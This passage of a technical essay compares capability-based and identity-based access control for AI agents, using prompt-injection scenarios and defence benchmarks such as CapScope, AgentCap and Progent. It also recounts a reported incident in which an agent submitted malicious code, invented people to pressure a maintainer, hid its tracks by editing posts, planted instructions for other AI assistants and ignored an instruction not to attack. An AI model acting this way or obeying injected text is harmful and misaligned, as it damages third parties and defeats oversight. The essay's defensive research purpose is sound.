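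This works if the agent asks for rights before it reads. If it can ask again afterward, the hidden text could lead it to request the right to delete, and whoever decides on requests would determine the outcome. The proposal also separates designation from authority. Each call contains both a file path and a separate capability identifier, so the proposal's capabilities are keys in Miller's classification, not object capabilities. An agent with keys from two people could still use one person's key on a file that the other had named.

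Object capabilities would close that gap, though hidden text could still influence which of its references the agent uses.

### A small share of the user's rights

An agent that checks a bank balance doesn't need permission to spend money. Bucci and colleagues argue that withholding that permission is more reliable than training or telling the agent not to spend, because the limit holds even if the agent tries to spend. Their argument is right, but it supports narrow permissions of any kind. A bank could also create a user account for the agent and give it read-only access through an ACL. With capabilities, users can give an agent a narrow part of their own authority without an administrator, and the agent can do the same for its helper.

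### Who answers for an agent

Bucci and colleagues also argue that knowing an agent's identity is of little use, since responsibility has to lie with the people behind it. Blocking a harmful agent by its identifier might stop that agent, but a malicious user can start another that behaves the same way. They propose that services require proof that a request is authorized instead of checking who sent it.

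An identifier can be useful even when nobody blames the agent. Suppose every agent in a company uses Alice's token, and private data turns up in a public code repository. Deville notes that investigators can't tell which agent was compromised, and that revoking the token could disconnect all of them. Separate identities would solve both problems, but so would separate capabilities, if the service logged which capability each request used.

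Bucci and colleagues use "delegation" only for access that someone can trace and revoke separately. They call sharing a credential "impersonation", and compare the credential to a nightclub's secret code. If you tell a friend your code, the club can't tell which of you came in, and it can't shut out your friend without shutting you out too.

### Seven aspects of sharing

Bucci and colleagues use a checklist from the capability researcher Marc Stiegler, who identified seven aspects of sharing that people rely on in the physical world. The table applies the checklist to capabilities and access control lists as people usually build them.

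| Aspect | What it requires | ACLs | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | sharing without undue delay | someone with the right to edit the list has to act | the holder passes on a reference |
| Attenuated | sharing part of a permission | yes, if the list has an entry type for that part | yes, and an intermediary can set finer limits |
| Chained | passing on what someone shared with you | usually only through the owner or an administrator | yes |
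| Composable | using permissions from different sources in one request | yes, but the account's permissions all apply at once | yes, and the request selects each one |
| Revocable | taking a permission back | yes, by deleting the entry | only with a forwarder, a record of copies or similar preparation |
| Accountable | naming a responsible party for each act of sharing | logs show accounts, but often not who asked for the change | needs an addition such as Horton or a signed chain |
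| Cross-organization | sharing between organizations that don't trust each other | the recipient needs an account or a recognized identity | yes for signed certificates, but a kernel's or language's own references work only inside that system |

Capabilities clearly handle chaining better than ACLs. Their advantage in dynamic sharing, the first row, is smaller than it looks, because Bucci and colleagues also count sharing as dynamic if an automated service does it, and a program that edits ACLs could be such a service. Neither capabilities nor ACLs provide accountability by themselves.

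Zagidulin and Caballero compared current standards against a similar list of criteria. The holder of a signed capability certificate can pass on authority without contacting any server, whereas OAuth, the mainstream web standard, requires a request to a central server. Every standard they examined requires a connection to withdraw authority.

Capabilities do well on the checklist partly because it is about sharing. A hospital might care more about listing everyone who can open a patient's record, which an ACL makes easier, or about blocking transfers that break its rules.

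### When nobody can list the permissions

Narrow grants are hard to write for open-ended tasks. In an example from Bucci and colleagues, a user wants an agent to avoid late fees by paying each bill the day before it is due. The agent needs permission to move money, but it might use that permission to make a risky investment. The user could grant a capability that pays only five known companies, up to a monthly limit, but then a bill from a sixth company would go unpaid.

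Deville discusses a case that seems harder, from the identity specialist Nicola Gallo. An agent books a rental car to fit a flight, but the flight becomes unavailable and the agent has to cancel the car. Nobody could have granted a right to cancel that booking before it existed, and a right to cancel any booking would be too broad. Deville proposes that the rental company issue a capability for cancelling booking CAR-123 when the agent makes the booking.

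This is ordinary practice in an object capability system, where a request that creates something can return a reference to it. The example is therefore a stronger argument against fixing all permissions at the start than against capabilities. But Deville's version also limits the capability to the agent that made the booking, which requires that agent to have an identity. If the agent crashes and loses the reference, its replacement needs another way to prove that it may cancel the booking. Gallo says this kind of recovery requires mechanisms beyond handing out capabilities.

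When an agent's access is too narrow, it can ask for more. Santos-Grueiro's temporary grants let agents do this in coding tasks, but somebody first had to write rules for what the agent could request. Bucci and colleagues think decisions about such requests need an automated policy manager, which probably can't be a language model, and they admit that defining its policies is hard.

### Approving without reading

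Without such rules, the requests go to a person. Bucci and colleagues warn of "May I?" fatigue, and advocates of identity-based control share the concern. In *Back to the Future* (August 2026), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of NIST, the US standards agency, compare it to an attack in which criminals send someone login prompts until the person approves one to make them stop. Fisher and Galluzzo give no figures for agents, but the Berkeley study of Android permissions makes the worry credible.

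Any system with narrow permissions has to prompt the user often, including one with a separate ACL entry for every agent and file. The prompts still weaken the case for capabilities, whose main attraction is that they make narrow grants easy. A file picker avoids some prompts, but only when a person is there to choose. Bucci and colleagues suggest keeping prompts for risky or preplanned decisions. Fisher and Galluzzo mention "flight plans", in which the user approves a set of actions in advance. Both approaches would reduce the number of prompts, but the agent would hold broader permissions between them.

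### Misusing a right the agent should have

The bill-paying agent needs its right to pay, so no access check can block a foolish payment and allow a wise one if both are within the limits. The same is true for an agent that deletes the wrong paragraph of a document it is supposed to edit.

Combining capabilities adds another risk, which Zagidulin calls the "patchwork problem" in Deville's article. An agent might get permission to read customer records from one person and permission to write to a public web page from another. Each grant is reasonable, but together they let the agent publish the records. Composability, one of Stiegler's seven aspects, allows this. An account with both permissions has the same problem. Bucci and colleagues describe a restriction that stops permissions granted for one task from combining with others. They would let people override it, since combining permissions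 is often the purpose of a task.

### Identity first

Organizations also have to show who did what. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026) asked, among other things, whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to the announcement for the conference talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

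Fisher and Galluzzo drew on those comments for their August article. They want organizations to treat agents as "first-class entities" with their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, all tied to the person or system that operates them. When an agent uses a person's password or account, logs can't distinguish the agent's actions from the person's. This matters most in fields such as finance and health care, where an organization may have to prove that a particular party made a transaction. They mention legal problems but don't name a law that requires agent identities. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions asked for durable logs that distinguish what a person intended from what an agent did.

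Another argument for the identity-first approach is that organizations already have staff, software and rules for managing identities, and an agent with its own identity fits into them. If a company's policy bars contractors from payroll data, an identity system can apply the rule to a contractor's agents too. A pure capability system would have to apply the rule when handing out references, and again whenever someone passed one on.

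In other respects, the two sides' positions are closer than their slogans suggest. Fisher and Galluzzo criticize long-lived tokens and broad access. They recommend short-lived tokens for a narrow purpose, with proof that the sender is the rightful holder. Such a token has much in common with a capability. Zagidulin and Caballero, who favor capabilities, require that a standard make it possible to distinguish an agent from its operator.

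There is still disagreement about whether identity should decide access or only be recorded. If a service looks up what Alice's agent may do, any text that prompts the agent can lead it to use any of those permissions. If the request carries its own authority, the service can log Alice's name without giving the agent her other rights. Capabilities therefore look better suited to deciding whether to allow a request, and identities to explaining it afterward. An organization with rules about categories of people will also need identities earlier, when it decides who should get a capability.

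### The July 2026 test

In July 2026, agents acted against real people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had told seven models to break into simulated computer networks, in 122 runs. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

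In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test's scope. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent files to real people and planted instructions for their AI coding assistants. One agent left public notes that later agents found and used. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

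None of the agents broke out of the sandbox. In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) says that in this case the agent's access was broader than the authority people meant to give it.

Suppose AISI had given each agent two capabilities, one for the simulated network and one for a downloader that fetches tools from an approved list. The agent could not have opened GitHub accounts, submitted code, messaged anyone or left notes for other agents, because all of these required access to public websites. A firewall with a list of permitted addresses would also have stopped most of this. But if the list had included GitHub so that the agent could download tools, the agent could still have posted the malicious code there. The downloader would have prevented this because it can only fetch, but an ACL system could use one too. So the case mainly supports giving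 agents narrow access, and only slightly favors capabilities over ACLs.

Agent identities would have helped GitHub very little, because the agent used accounts it had made up and had no reason to present an official identifier. GitHub's permissions did keep it from adding the code without approval, so it tried to get a maintainer and other people's coding assistants, all of which had more authority, to act for it. If it had succeeded, they would have been its confused deputies. Narrower access for AISI's agents would not protect that project from anyone else's agents.

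A narrower grant also wouldn't have changed what the model tried to do. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the attack with simulated websites and edited the summary of earlier work that the model was reading. With 16 additions indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, Mythos 5 attacked in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. They point out that such an instruction would normally come from the user or the system's operator, so the figure may not apply to instructions from those sources. A downloader that couldn't post would still have blocked those three attacks.

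The agent might have looked for a flaw in the downloader instead. A capability is only as strong as the software that enforces it, and Bhushan contrasts AISI's case with an OpenAI incident in which models bypassed the isolation controls themselves. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules, and narrower access wouldn't have corrected that mistake.

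Restricting the downloads would also have changed what the test measured, because AISI wanted to know what the models could do with an attacker's resources, and nobody could list every tool a model might find useful. AISI still decided to tighten internet access, monitor tests as they run and redesign them. By October, it had made these changes and could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

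## Can a language model hold an unforgeable reference?

Capabilities can limit an agent only if the agent can hold them. A language model is an unusual holder because it reads and writes text. Anyone can copy text, and a model can write any string, including one it has guessed or found in a supplier's contract. To use a file, the model has to write something that identifies the file, much as a program does when it calls `open()`.

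Operating systems protect capabilities by marking them in memory, signing them, or keeping them where programs can't alter them. Marking doesn't work for a language model, because a word in its input has no hidden bit that shows whether it is genuine. That leaves secret or signed strings, and references that stay outside the model. Some proposals skip this problem. In *OCapN and Structural Authority in Agentic AI*, the blogger serefayar suggests giving each agent its own isolated set of objects, but doesn't explain how the model's text would become a reference to one of them.

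In the example of the two supplier contracts, the agent needs the rights to read contract-a, read contract-b and write the summary. A harness could provide these rights in at least five ways.

### A secret token in the model's text

The harness could put a long random string into the prompt for each file the model is allowed to open. The model copies a string into its tool call, and the file server opens the matching file. If the model reads a contract with a hidden instruction to open the salary list, it can't open that file because it doesn't have the string and can't guess it. Each string both names a file and grants access to it. In practice, people more often paste in one key for a whole account, so the request still has to name the file separately.

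As with any bearer token, the main weakness is leakage. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) lists places where a copy can end up, including the stored conversation, execution traces, messages to other agents and the output users see.

Secrets can also enter the model's text by accident. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and Liu, 2026) examined 17,022 agent skills (add-on packages for agents) from a public marketplace. Debug logging accounted for 73.5 percent of the vulnerabilities it found, because agent frameworks feed a program's printed output back to the model. A developer can therefore keep a token out of the prompt and still expose it by printing it.

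### A name that the harness checks

The model could instead write `read("contract-a")`, and the harness could check a table of this agent's permissions before opening the file. The model sees no secrets, and a request for the salary file fails.

In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case. A user asks an agent to summarize a confidential contract, and the agent passes the formatting to a worker agent. A hidden clause tells the worker to send the contract's restrictive covenants to an outside address. DelegateGuard records each capability's holder, its purpose, the kinds of data and operations it covers, the permitted destinations and how many more times agents may pass it on. The worker's capability lets it send data only to the user, so DelegateGuard refuses the request.

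Tran-Truong and colleagues call the identifiers of these records unforgeable. But DelegateGuard also checks that the requesting agent is the recorded holder and that the destination it names is on the permitted list. It therefore decides by identity and name, as an ACL does, though with more conditions. *ToolFence* (2026) similarly uses "capability" for a record of a tool, an operation and limits on the arguments. *AgentCap* (2026) issues capabilities for a particular agent and session.

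### A number in a private list

The harness could open the three files itself, keep the references in a list, and tell the model what each position contains:

```
1: contract-a (read)
2: contract-b (read)
3: summary (write)
```

The model then writes `read(1)`, much as a Unix program uses a file descriptor. Writing `read(4)` does nothing, and emailing the number 1 to a supplier does not give the supplier access.

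The labels don't have to be numbers. If the harness used "contract-a" as a label, the model's call would look exactly as it did in the previous design, but the harness would interpret it differently. A harness that looks up "contract-a" on the company's server and then checks the agent's permission treats the name and the right separately. If the harness looks only in the agent's own list, "salaries" refers to nothing because it isn't on that list. The label "contract-a" also keeps referring to the original file if someone gives another file the same name, as a file descriptor would.

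Short labels suit models too. According to Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*, replacing random identifiers with meaningful names, or with numbers counted from zero, made its Claude models significantly more precise in retrieval tasks. Bhayani (2026), in *Using Plain Integers in MCP Tool Parameters Cuts Agent Errors*, explains that a model asked for a long random identifier tends to produce one that looks right but doesn't exist. With numbered labels, though, a model that writes 2 instead of 1 opens the wrong contract, whereas an invented identifier would just fail. Including the file's name in the label would make this mistake less likely.

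An agent can't share a file by sending its number. If it writes "read 1" to a helper agent, the 1 refers to whatever comes first in the helper's own list. The agent has to ask the harness to copy the reference into the helper's list. The harness therefore handles references separately from text, and the same separation defeats Boebert's attack.

### A signed token bound to one agent and session

*The Agent Access Model*, a Cloudflare article by Silverlock, proposes a token that identifies which agent is acting, for whom and on what task. The token expires when the task ends. The issuer binds it to a cryptographic key that the harness holds and the model never receives. Each request needs a proof made with that key, so someone who copies only the token can't use it.

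For the contract comparison, the token might authorize the agent to read the two contracts and write the summary for the next ten minutes. The agent then has to name a file in each request, so naming a file is again separate from holding the right to access it.

This separation leaves a gap. DPoP, the standard Silverlock suggests for the proof, covers a request's method and web address, but not its body, query parameters or tool arguments. If the file's name is in the body, the proof stays valid even if the name changes. Silverlock therefore requires the harness to finalize the whole request before checking it, and then send it unchanged.

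### A variable in a program the model writes

The model could also write a short program, which the harness runs with three variables already set:

```js
summary.write(compare(contractA.read(), contractB.read()));
```

In a capability-safe language, `contractA` is a reference to one file, and `salaries` is an undefined variable. The model still writes only text, but the language's rules determine which words in that text stand for references. The variables work like the labels in a private list. The program can also pass a reference to a function, or wrap it in an object that grants less authority, without going through the harness.

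*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon harness that uses this approach in Lean, a language for both programs and mathematical proofs. Any code that fetches a web page has to supply a network token, and only the module that defines the token's type can create one. Code that tries to make its own token doesn't compile. Eisenach and colleagues proved that L3M creates tokens only for authority in the agent's grant, but they rely on checks during compilation, rather than a proof, to keep programs from forging tokens.

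L3M's tokens are broader than references to single resources. A network token contains a list of permitted sites. The program supplies the web address as a separate string, and L3M checks it against the list, so the token alone doesn't identify which site the program is requesting.

### Comparing the five designs

In the table, leaking a right means giving an outsider something they can use without the agent. The model can leak the contents of a contract under any of these designs.

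| Design | What the model sees | Can it forge a right? | Can it leak a right? | Are naming the file and holding the right one act? | Can an injected instruction choose among the rights held? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret token | the secret | no, if it is long and random | yes | yes, with one token per file | yes |
| Checked name | file names | no | no | no | yes |
| Number in a private list | short labels | no | no | yes | yes |
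| Signed, bound token | nothing secret that works without the harness's key | no | no | no, if the token covers several files | yes |
| Variable in a program | variable names | no, in a capability-safe language | no | yes, with one reference per file | yes, if the model writes the program after reading the contract |

The private list and the variable are object capabilities, provided that each entry leads to one object and agents can pass it on only through existing connections. The secret token is a key in Miller's classification. The checked name is a finer-grained access list, even if the harness sorts it by agent instead of by file. The signed token is close to such a list too, since it is roughly one signed row of the access matrix, carried by the agent's harness.

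The literature calls nearly all of these "capabilities". Some agent research also uses the word for labels attached to data or, as is usual in AI, for skills. *Agentao* (2026), which describes another harness, counts tools, skills and wrappers around sub-agents as capabilities. Eisenach and colleagues mean skills when they write "Capability grows; authority does not", but they also call their permissions capability tokens.

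Strictly speaking, a model can't hold an object capability. The harness holds the references, and the model chooses among them by name. A hidden line can still influence that choice, as in the earlier example of the approved and rejected supplier lists. None of the five designs prevents this.

Eisenach and colleagues assume that an attack on the model succeeds and rely on the grant to limit the damage. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of data can't prevent leaks to a permitted destination that outsiders can observe. Silverlock proposes a "Trust Ratchet" that removes some of the agent's rights, such as access to outside addresses, before the model receives protected data. Those rights don't return until someone authorizes a new task. The agent could then read and summarize a contract, but it could no longer email anyone outside the company.

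### Agent libOS

Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a runtime that keeps an agent's rights outside the model. It runs on top of an ordinary operating system and treats each agent as a process, with its own tools, stored objects and capabilities. The contract comparison might go like this:

1. A person starts a process for the agent and grants it the right to read the two contracts and write the summary.
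2. The model sees a general tool for reading files, but seeing a tool doesn't give it access to any file.
3. A hidden line leads the model to request the salary list. The tool passes the request to the runtime, which checks the process's capabilities and refuses.
4. The agent creates a helper by copying itself. The helper doesn't inherit the right to write files unless someone grants it.

Zhang's rule for stored objects is "Names are not capabilities." A process that knows an object's name still needs either the right to read it or a handle to it. Handles also let a process copy a file without the file's contents entering the model's text. If an agent only has to file a contract in another folder, the model never needs to read the contract, so an instruction hidden in it has no effect.

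Agent libOS mixes two of the five designs. Its handles resemble entries in a private list, but its ordinary file paths are checked names. The model writes a path, and the runtime checks whether the process may use it. Agents can also write their own tools, which run in isolation and can act only by calling the runtime. The runtime checks those calls against all the capabilities of the process using the tool. A generated tool that needs one contract can therefore use the agent's access to both contracts, so authority is still ambient inside each process.

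For outside services, a later version lets the model use only identifiers registered in advance, and the model can't supply its own web addresses or passwords. Zhang uses the version-control program Git to show why this is necessary. Git accepts so many options that a model free to write the arguments to a Git command could indirectly choose a program to run or a place to send data.

Zhang tested the later version on 33 scripted tasks. None of the 119 actions it carried out was unauthorized, compared with 20 of 29 in a simple setup where tools acted directly. Two unauthorized actions got through when Zhang turned off the separation between processes' objects, and one got through when helpers could inherit more rights. Because a script chose the actions, these results show that the checks work as designed, but not how a model behaves under attack. In 12 further runs with a real model, some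 with injected instructions, the agent always finished its task and stayed within its authority. That is a small sample from one model, and Zhang acknowledges that a malicious document could still persuade an agent to do something harmful that its grants allow.

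## Do separate capabilities for each agent reduce successful attacks?

When several agents share a task, the harness can keep a separate set of rights for each one. A helper that reads untrusted text can then have fewer rights than the agent that edits files. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev tested this with CapScope, a system for coding agents, in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026). CapScope stopped most of the attacks that succeeded when all the agents shared one set of rights.

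### How CapScope assigns rights

In CapScope's test workflow, an orchestrator agent diagnoses the problem and assigns the work. A runner runs the failing tests, a patcher edits the source code, and a verifier runs the tests again. Suppose an attacker has tampered with a test file so that it prints an official-looking note. In the note, the attacker claims that a signing key has changed and requests a new value in `src/auth/keys.py`. The attacker chose that value and could use it to forge login tokens. The runner reads the note. A filter for suspicious requests would probably miss this one because its target is an ordinary source file.

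CapScope assigns and checks rights in four steps:

1. Before any agent reads the project, a separate call to a model predicts which files and commands the task will need. This call includes the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents.
2. Ordinary code validates the prediction and turns it into a ceiling for the whole task. The orchestrator gets its own rights, which may allow only reading.
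3. When the orchestrator delegates a job, it requests rights for the sub-agent. The harness adds any that the role normally needs and drops everything above the ceiling.
4. At every tool call, the harness looks up the rights of the agent that made the call, and refuses if none of them covers it.

A capability here is a pair (e, φ), where e is an effect (reading, writing or executing) and φ is a test of a tool call's arguments. A pair covers a call if the tool has effect e and φ accepts the arguments. A sub-agent can receive (e, φ′) only if the ceiling contains some (e, φ) such that φ accepts everything φ′ accepts. Permission to write anywhere in `src/` can therefore shrink to permission to write only `src/parser.py`, but a sub-agent can't widen it again. The harness also splits compound commands and checks each part, so permission to run the testing program `pytest` doesn't cover a second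 command added after it.

In the example, the runner may read the tests and run `pytest`, but it has no write access. If it follows the note and tries to change the key, the harness blocks the change.

However, the tampered test file in this example is itself a program that runs whenever the runner uses `pytest`, so it could change the key directly without persuading any agent. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that an allowed command can run untrusted code, so CapScope still needs a sandbox.

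### Results from 300 repairs

Bouras and colleagues used five small Python projects, each with one bug, such as an off-by-one error in a date range. They hid the same instruction in one of five places: the README, a skill file, a source comment, the test output, or AGENTS.md, a file of instructions that the harness loads automatically. The instruction was to do something that could be legitimate in another task, such as writing to a project file. An agent that obeyed left a marker on the disk that a normal repair never creates.

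They ran each combination three times under four conditions, always with the same four agent roles and the same model, qwen3.5-flash:

- **Full access:** every agent could do whatever the user could.
- **Fixed blocklist:** every agent followed the same general rules, which blocked familiar dangers such as password files and the `sudo` command.
- **One policy per task:** all the agents shared a narrower policy, based on the request and the project's structure and fixed before any agent read the hidden text.
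- **CapScope:** each agent had its own rights.

| | Full access | Fixed blocklist | One policy per task | CapScope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 47 of 75 | 46 of 75 | 33 of 75 | 3 of 75 |
| Repair succeeded | 72 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 68 of 75 |
| Mean time | 145 seconds | 140 seconds | 194 seconds | 316 seconds |

The blocklist barely helped because the attacks relied on ordinary actions. The task policy blocked some of those actions, but it had to allow source edits for the patcher, so it also allowed them for the runner.

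CapScope did little to stop the model from proposing the attacker's action. The model still did so in 34 of the 75 runs, but the harness allowed the action in only three.

CapScope was slow, partly because five runs reached the 15-minute limit. The median run took 208 seconds, but even without those five runs the mean would have been about 274 seconds. In 27 of the 34 runs where the model proposed the attack, it did so more than once, and each refusal led to more work. Setting up sub-agents and their rights may also have taken time, but the experiment didn't measure these delays separately. Bouras and colleagues suggest that a person could end the retries by rejecting the first request.

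### The attacks that got through and the repairs that failed

All three successful attacks on CapScope came through AGENTS.md. Attacks through that file also succeeded most often under the shared task policy, 11 out of 15 times, compared with seven each for the README and skill file and four each for source comments and test output.

Bouras and colleagues give two explanations for the remaining attacks. A sub-agent may have received more access than it needed, such as to a whole directory instead of one file. Or the hidden text may have changed how the orchestrator described a job, so that the sub-agent received a right the attacker wanted. The ceiling still applied, but a model that had already read the attacker's text helped decide how to divide the rights under it.

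Mellafe Zuvic (2026) argues in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* that no part of an agent's policy should come from a model's output, even if the model produced it in advance. CapScope's ceiling breaks this rule, but the risk seems small because the model has seen only the user's request and the file names. An attacker could hide instructions in a file name, but the experiment didn't test this. The rights of sub-agents are a bigger concern because the orchestrator can request them after reading untrusted files. A developer could instead fix the rights for each role before the agents start, but the orchestrator would then be less able to adapt to what it finds.

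The seven failed repairs had several causes:

- In two runs, the initial prediction left out the right to edit the file that contained the bug.
- In two runs, the runner proposed the correct edit but wasn't allowed to make it, and nobody passed it to the patcher.
- In three runs, the tests passed at the end but the session ran out of time, which counted as a failure.

Bouras and colleagues attribute only the two prediction errors to a ceiling that was too narrow. Separating rights arguably also prevented the two edits that never reached the patcher, because a runner with write access could have finished those repairs. Still, CapScope completed as many repairs as the shared task policy did.

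### What the CapScope comparison isolates

The shared task policy is a strong baseline because, like CapScope's ceiling, it was specific to the task and fixed before any agent read the hidden text. The main difference was that CapScope gave each agent its own rights. The drop from 33 successful attacks to three is therefore good evidence that separate rights help, at least in small repairs with this model.

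The experiment is much weaker evidence for capabilities over ACLs. Bouras and colleagues say CapScope is not an object-capability system, because the model still names files with strings and the harness checks those names against a table. CapScope makes each running agent a separate subject (property B), but it doesn't prevent an agent from naming a file it may not use (property A). An operating system could produce the same refusal if the runner had its own account without permission to write in `src/`, but the experiment didn't test that setup.

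CapScope can also allow a confused deputy. After the harness refuses to let the runner change the key, the runner can report the note to the orchestrator. If the orchestrator accepts the note as true, it can ask the patcher to change the key, and the patcher's right to edit `src/` covers that file.

### AgentCap's signed tokens

*AgentCap* describes a design in which an agent needs a signed token for each tool call. The token specifies the agent, session, action, resource and the purpose the model declared. It also includes its issue and expiry times, the number of calls it allows and the agent's trust score. The other fields are an identifier, a list of prerequisites, a list of capabilities the agent may not combine with this one, and a link to the audit record.

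A policy engine issues the token only if all seven of these conditions hold:

- The agent is not in quarantine.
- The requested capability is in the catalog.
- Protected arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, don't come only from untrusted text.
- The policy permits the declared purpose.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent already has every prerequisite capability in the same session.
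- The new capability wouldn't complete a forbidden combination.

In the banking policy, an agent that wants to send money must already have the capability to check the balance. The token it receives lasts 30 seconds and allows one payment. If a transaction record contains a hidden instruction to pay an attacker, the engine blocks the payment because the recipient's name appears only in untrusted text. The declared purpose offers less protection because the model writes it and may be following the attacker's instructions.

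Before a call runs, a gateway checks the token's signature and confirms that the agent presenting the token is the one named in it. An agent can delegate a token to a sub-agent in the same session, but the delegated token can't last longer or allow more calls, and it must cover the same action and resource. An agent that may write to a folder therefore can't use this mechanism to give a sub-agent access to just one file in the folder, although narrowing access in this way is a common reason to attenuate a capability.

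AgentCap combines capabilities with access control lists (ACLs). Its tokens are unforgeable and agents can delegate them, but each token names its holder, and a central policy decides whether to issue it, as an ACL would. AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30 percent with every refused request. The banking policy requires a score of 0.8 for a payment, and one refusal would leave an agent at 0.56, so an attacker might be able to block legitimate payments by provoking a single bad request.

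### AgentCap's results and the comparison with Progent

*AgentCap* reports tests on two sets of simulated attacks. AgentDojo has 949 attacked cases involving banking, travel, Slack and office work, and InjecAgent has 1,054. The table shows the results without and with AgentCap:

| | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed during an attack |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
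| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% |

Without an attack, AgentCap lowered task completion by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o were only requests for a misleading written answer, which a check on tool calls can't stop. Others used an argument that the policy didn't protect, or a value from a field that nobody had labeled as untrusted.

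Each condition ran only once, so the results include no measure of random variation. The drops in successful attacks are probably too large to be due to chance, but the one-point gain in completed tasks in the first row could be.

Both benchmarks use a single agent, so these results don't show whether separate capabilities for each agent help. AgentCap's delegation rules were tested only in small controlled scenarios, where they blocked all nine attempts to exceed delegated rights or reuse them in another session. The benchmarks also can't separate the effect of the tokens from the effect of the policy. The engine decides whether to allow each call just before it happens, so it could probably have blocked the same calls without issuing tokens.

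The comparison with Progent has a similar problem. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks each tool call against rules about the tool and its arguments. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only to Alice. Calls that match no rule fail. A model writes the initial rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, then checks whether the new rules would allow any call the old ones did not. If they would, the change needs approval.

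In Shi and colleagues' own tests with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on another benchmark, ASB, even though every expansion of the agent's permissions was approved automatically.

*AgentCap* reports that its system let fewer attacks through on AgentDojo than Progent did, and completed more tasks. With GPT-4o and no attack, AgentCap completed 78.4 percent of tasks and Progent 68.0 percent. During attacks, the figures were 74.9 and 59.6 percent. But AgentCap's policies were written by hand, using the benchmark's tools and task descriptions, and then frozen. A model wrote Progent's policies during the test, and they often rejected harmless arguments the model hadn't anticipated. When Shi and colleagues had a person review Progent's rules, successful attacks on AgentDojo fell to zero. The difference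 between the two systems may therefore depend more on who wrote the policies than on whether the system issues tokens.

Shi and colleagues also tested Progent with a coordinator and six specialist agents, all under one shared policy. It stopped more than 95 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. They describe giving each agent its own policy but didn't test that setup. In CapScope's tests, a shared policy let through 33 of 75 attacks. The results may differ because Bouras and colleagues deliberately chose attacks whose actions resembled normal repair work. Separate rights help most when an attacker wants an action that another agent legitimately needs to take.

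### Tests with other baselines

A model can respond differently each time it runs, so two access systems tested in separate runs may receive different requests. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, avoided this by recording a model's request once and replaying it from the same starting state under four kinds of access control. The experiment used 128 scenarios and five small models running locally.

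The first kind was a signed token with no limits on actions or resources. The others limited the agent to what the task needed, using a narrower token, a narrower token bound to its sender's cryptographic key, or a separate policy engine. After reading the attacker's text, the models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks. The broad token let 1,649 of them run, and the three narrower systems let none run. (The other 405 failed even with the broad token, so the narrower systems deserve no credit for those.)

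The result of this test depended on the limits on access, not on the form of the credential. Hagverdiyev points out that a correctly enforced limit should result in zero successful attacks. The test also didn't include attacks with stolen tokens, which binding a token to its sender is meant to stop.

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested a signed approval and a policy check separately. In their workflow, a validator agent approves actions and an executor carries them out. They replaced the validator with a compromised program that had the signing key. Every unsafe action went through with only the signature check, just as with no protection, and none went through with only the policy check. The signature check couldn't stop these actions because anyone with the signing key can create whatever approval they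 want, just as someone with an administrator's password could edit an ACL. The test had no attacker without the key, which is the case signatures are designed for, so it doesn't show that signed capabilities are useless.

Tran-Truong and colleagues compared DelegateGuard with fixed allowlists and other defenses. In single-step tests, two open models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 cases, and DelegateGuard blocked all of them. In longer conversations, it reduced leaks from 84 to 20 percent. Its advantage over the allowlists came from cases where someone had withdrawn a permission, or where the same tool could handle both permitted and forbidden data. A fixed allowlist stays the same after someone withdraws a permission, but an administrator or program can edit an ACL, so the comparison doesn't show that a capability system would do better than an up-to-date ACL.

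Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, used an even weaker baseline, a single broad credential. They found that a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions in a simulated environment with that credential, but an average of 1.5 with their system. Almost any working limit would do well against a credential that allows everything. They also used scripted agents, and they work for a company that sells a related product.

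### What a fair test would hold constant

To compare capabilities with identity-based control, a researcher would need to give both the same permissions. Several other things should also stay the same:

- The agents should use the same models and divide the work in the same way.
- The same person or program should write the policies for every condition, using the same information.
- Permissions should start and end at the same times. Santos-Grueiro did this well in the comparison that changed only whether PORTICO withdrew access.
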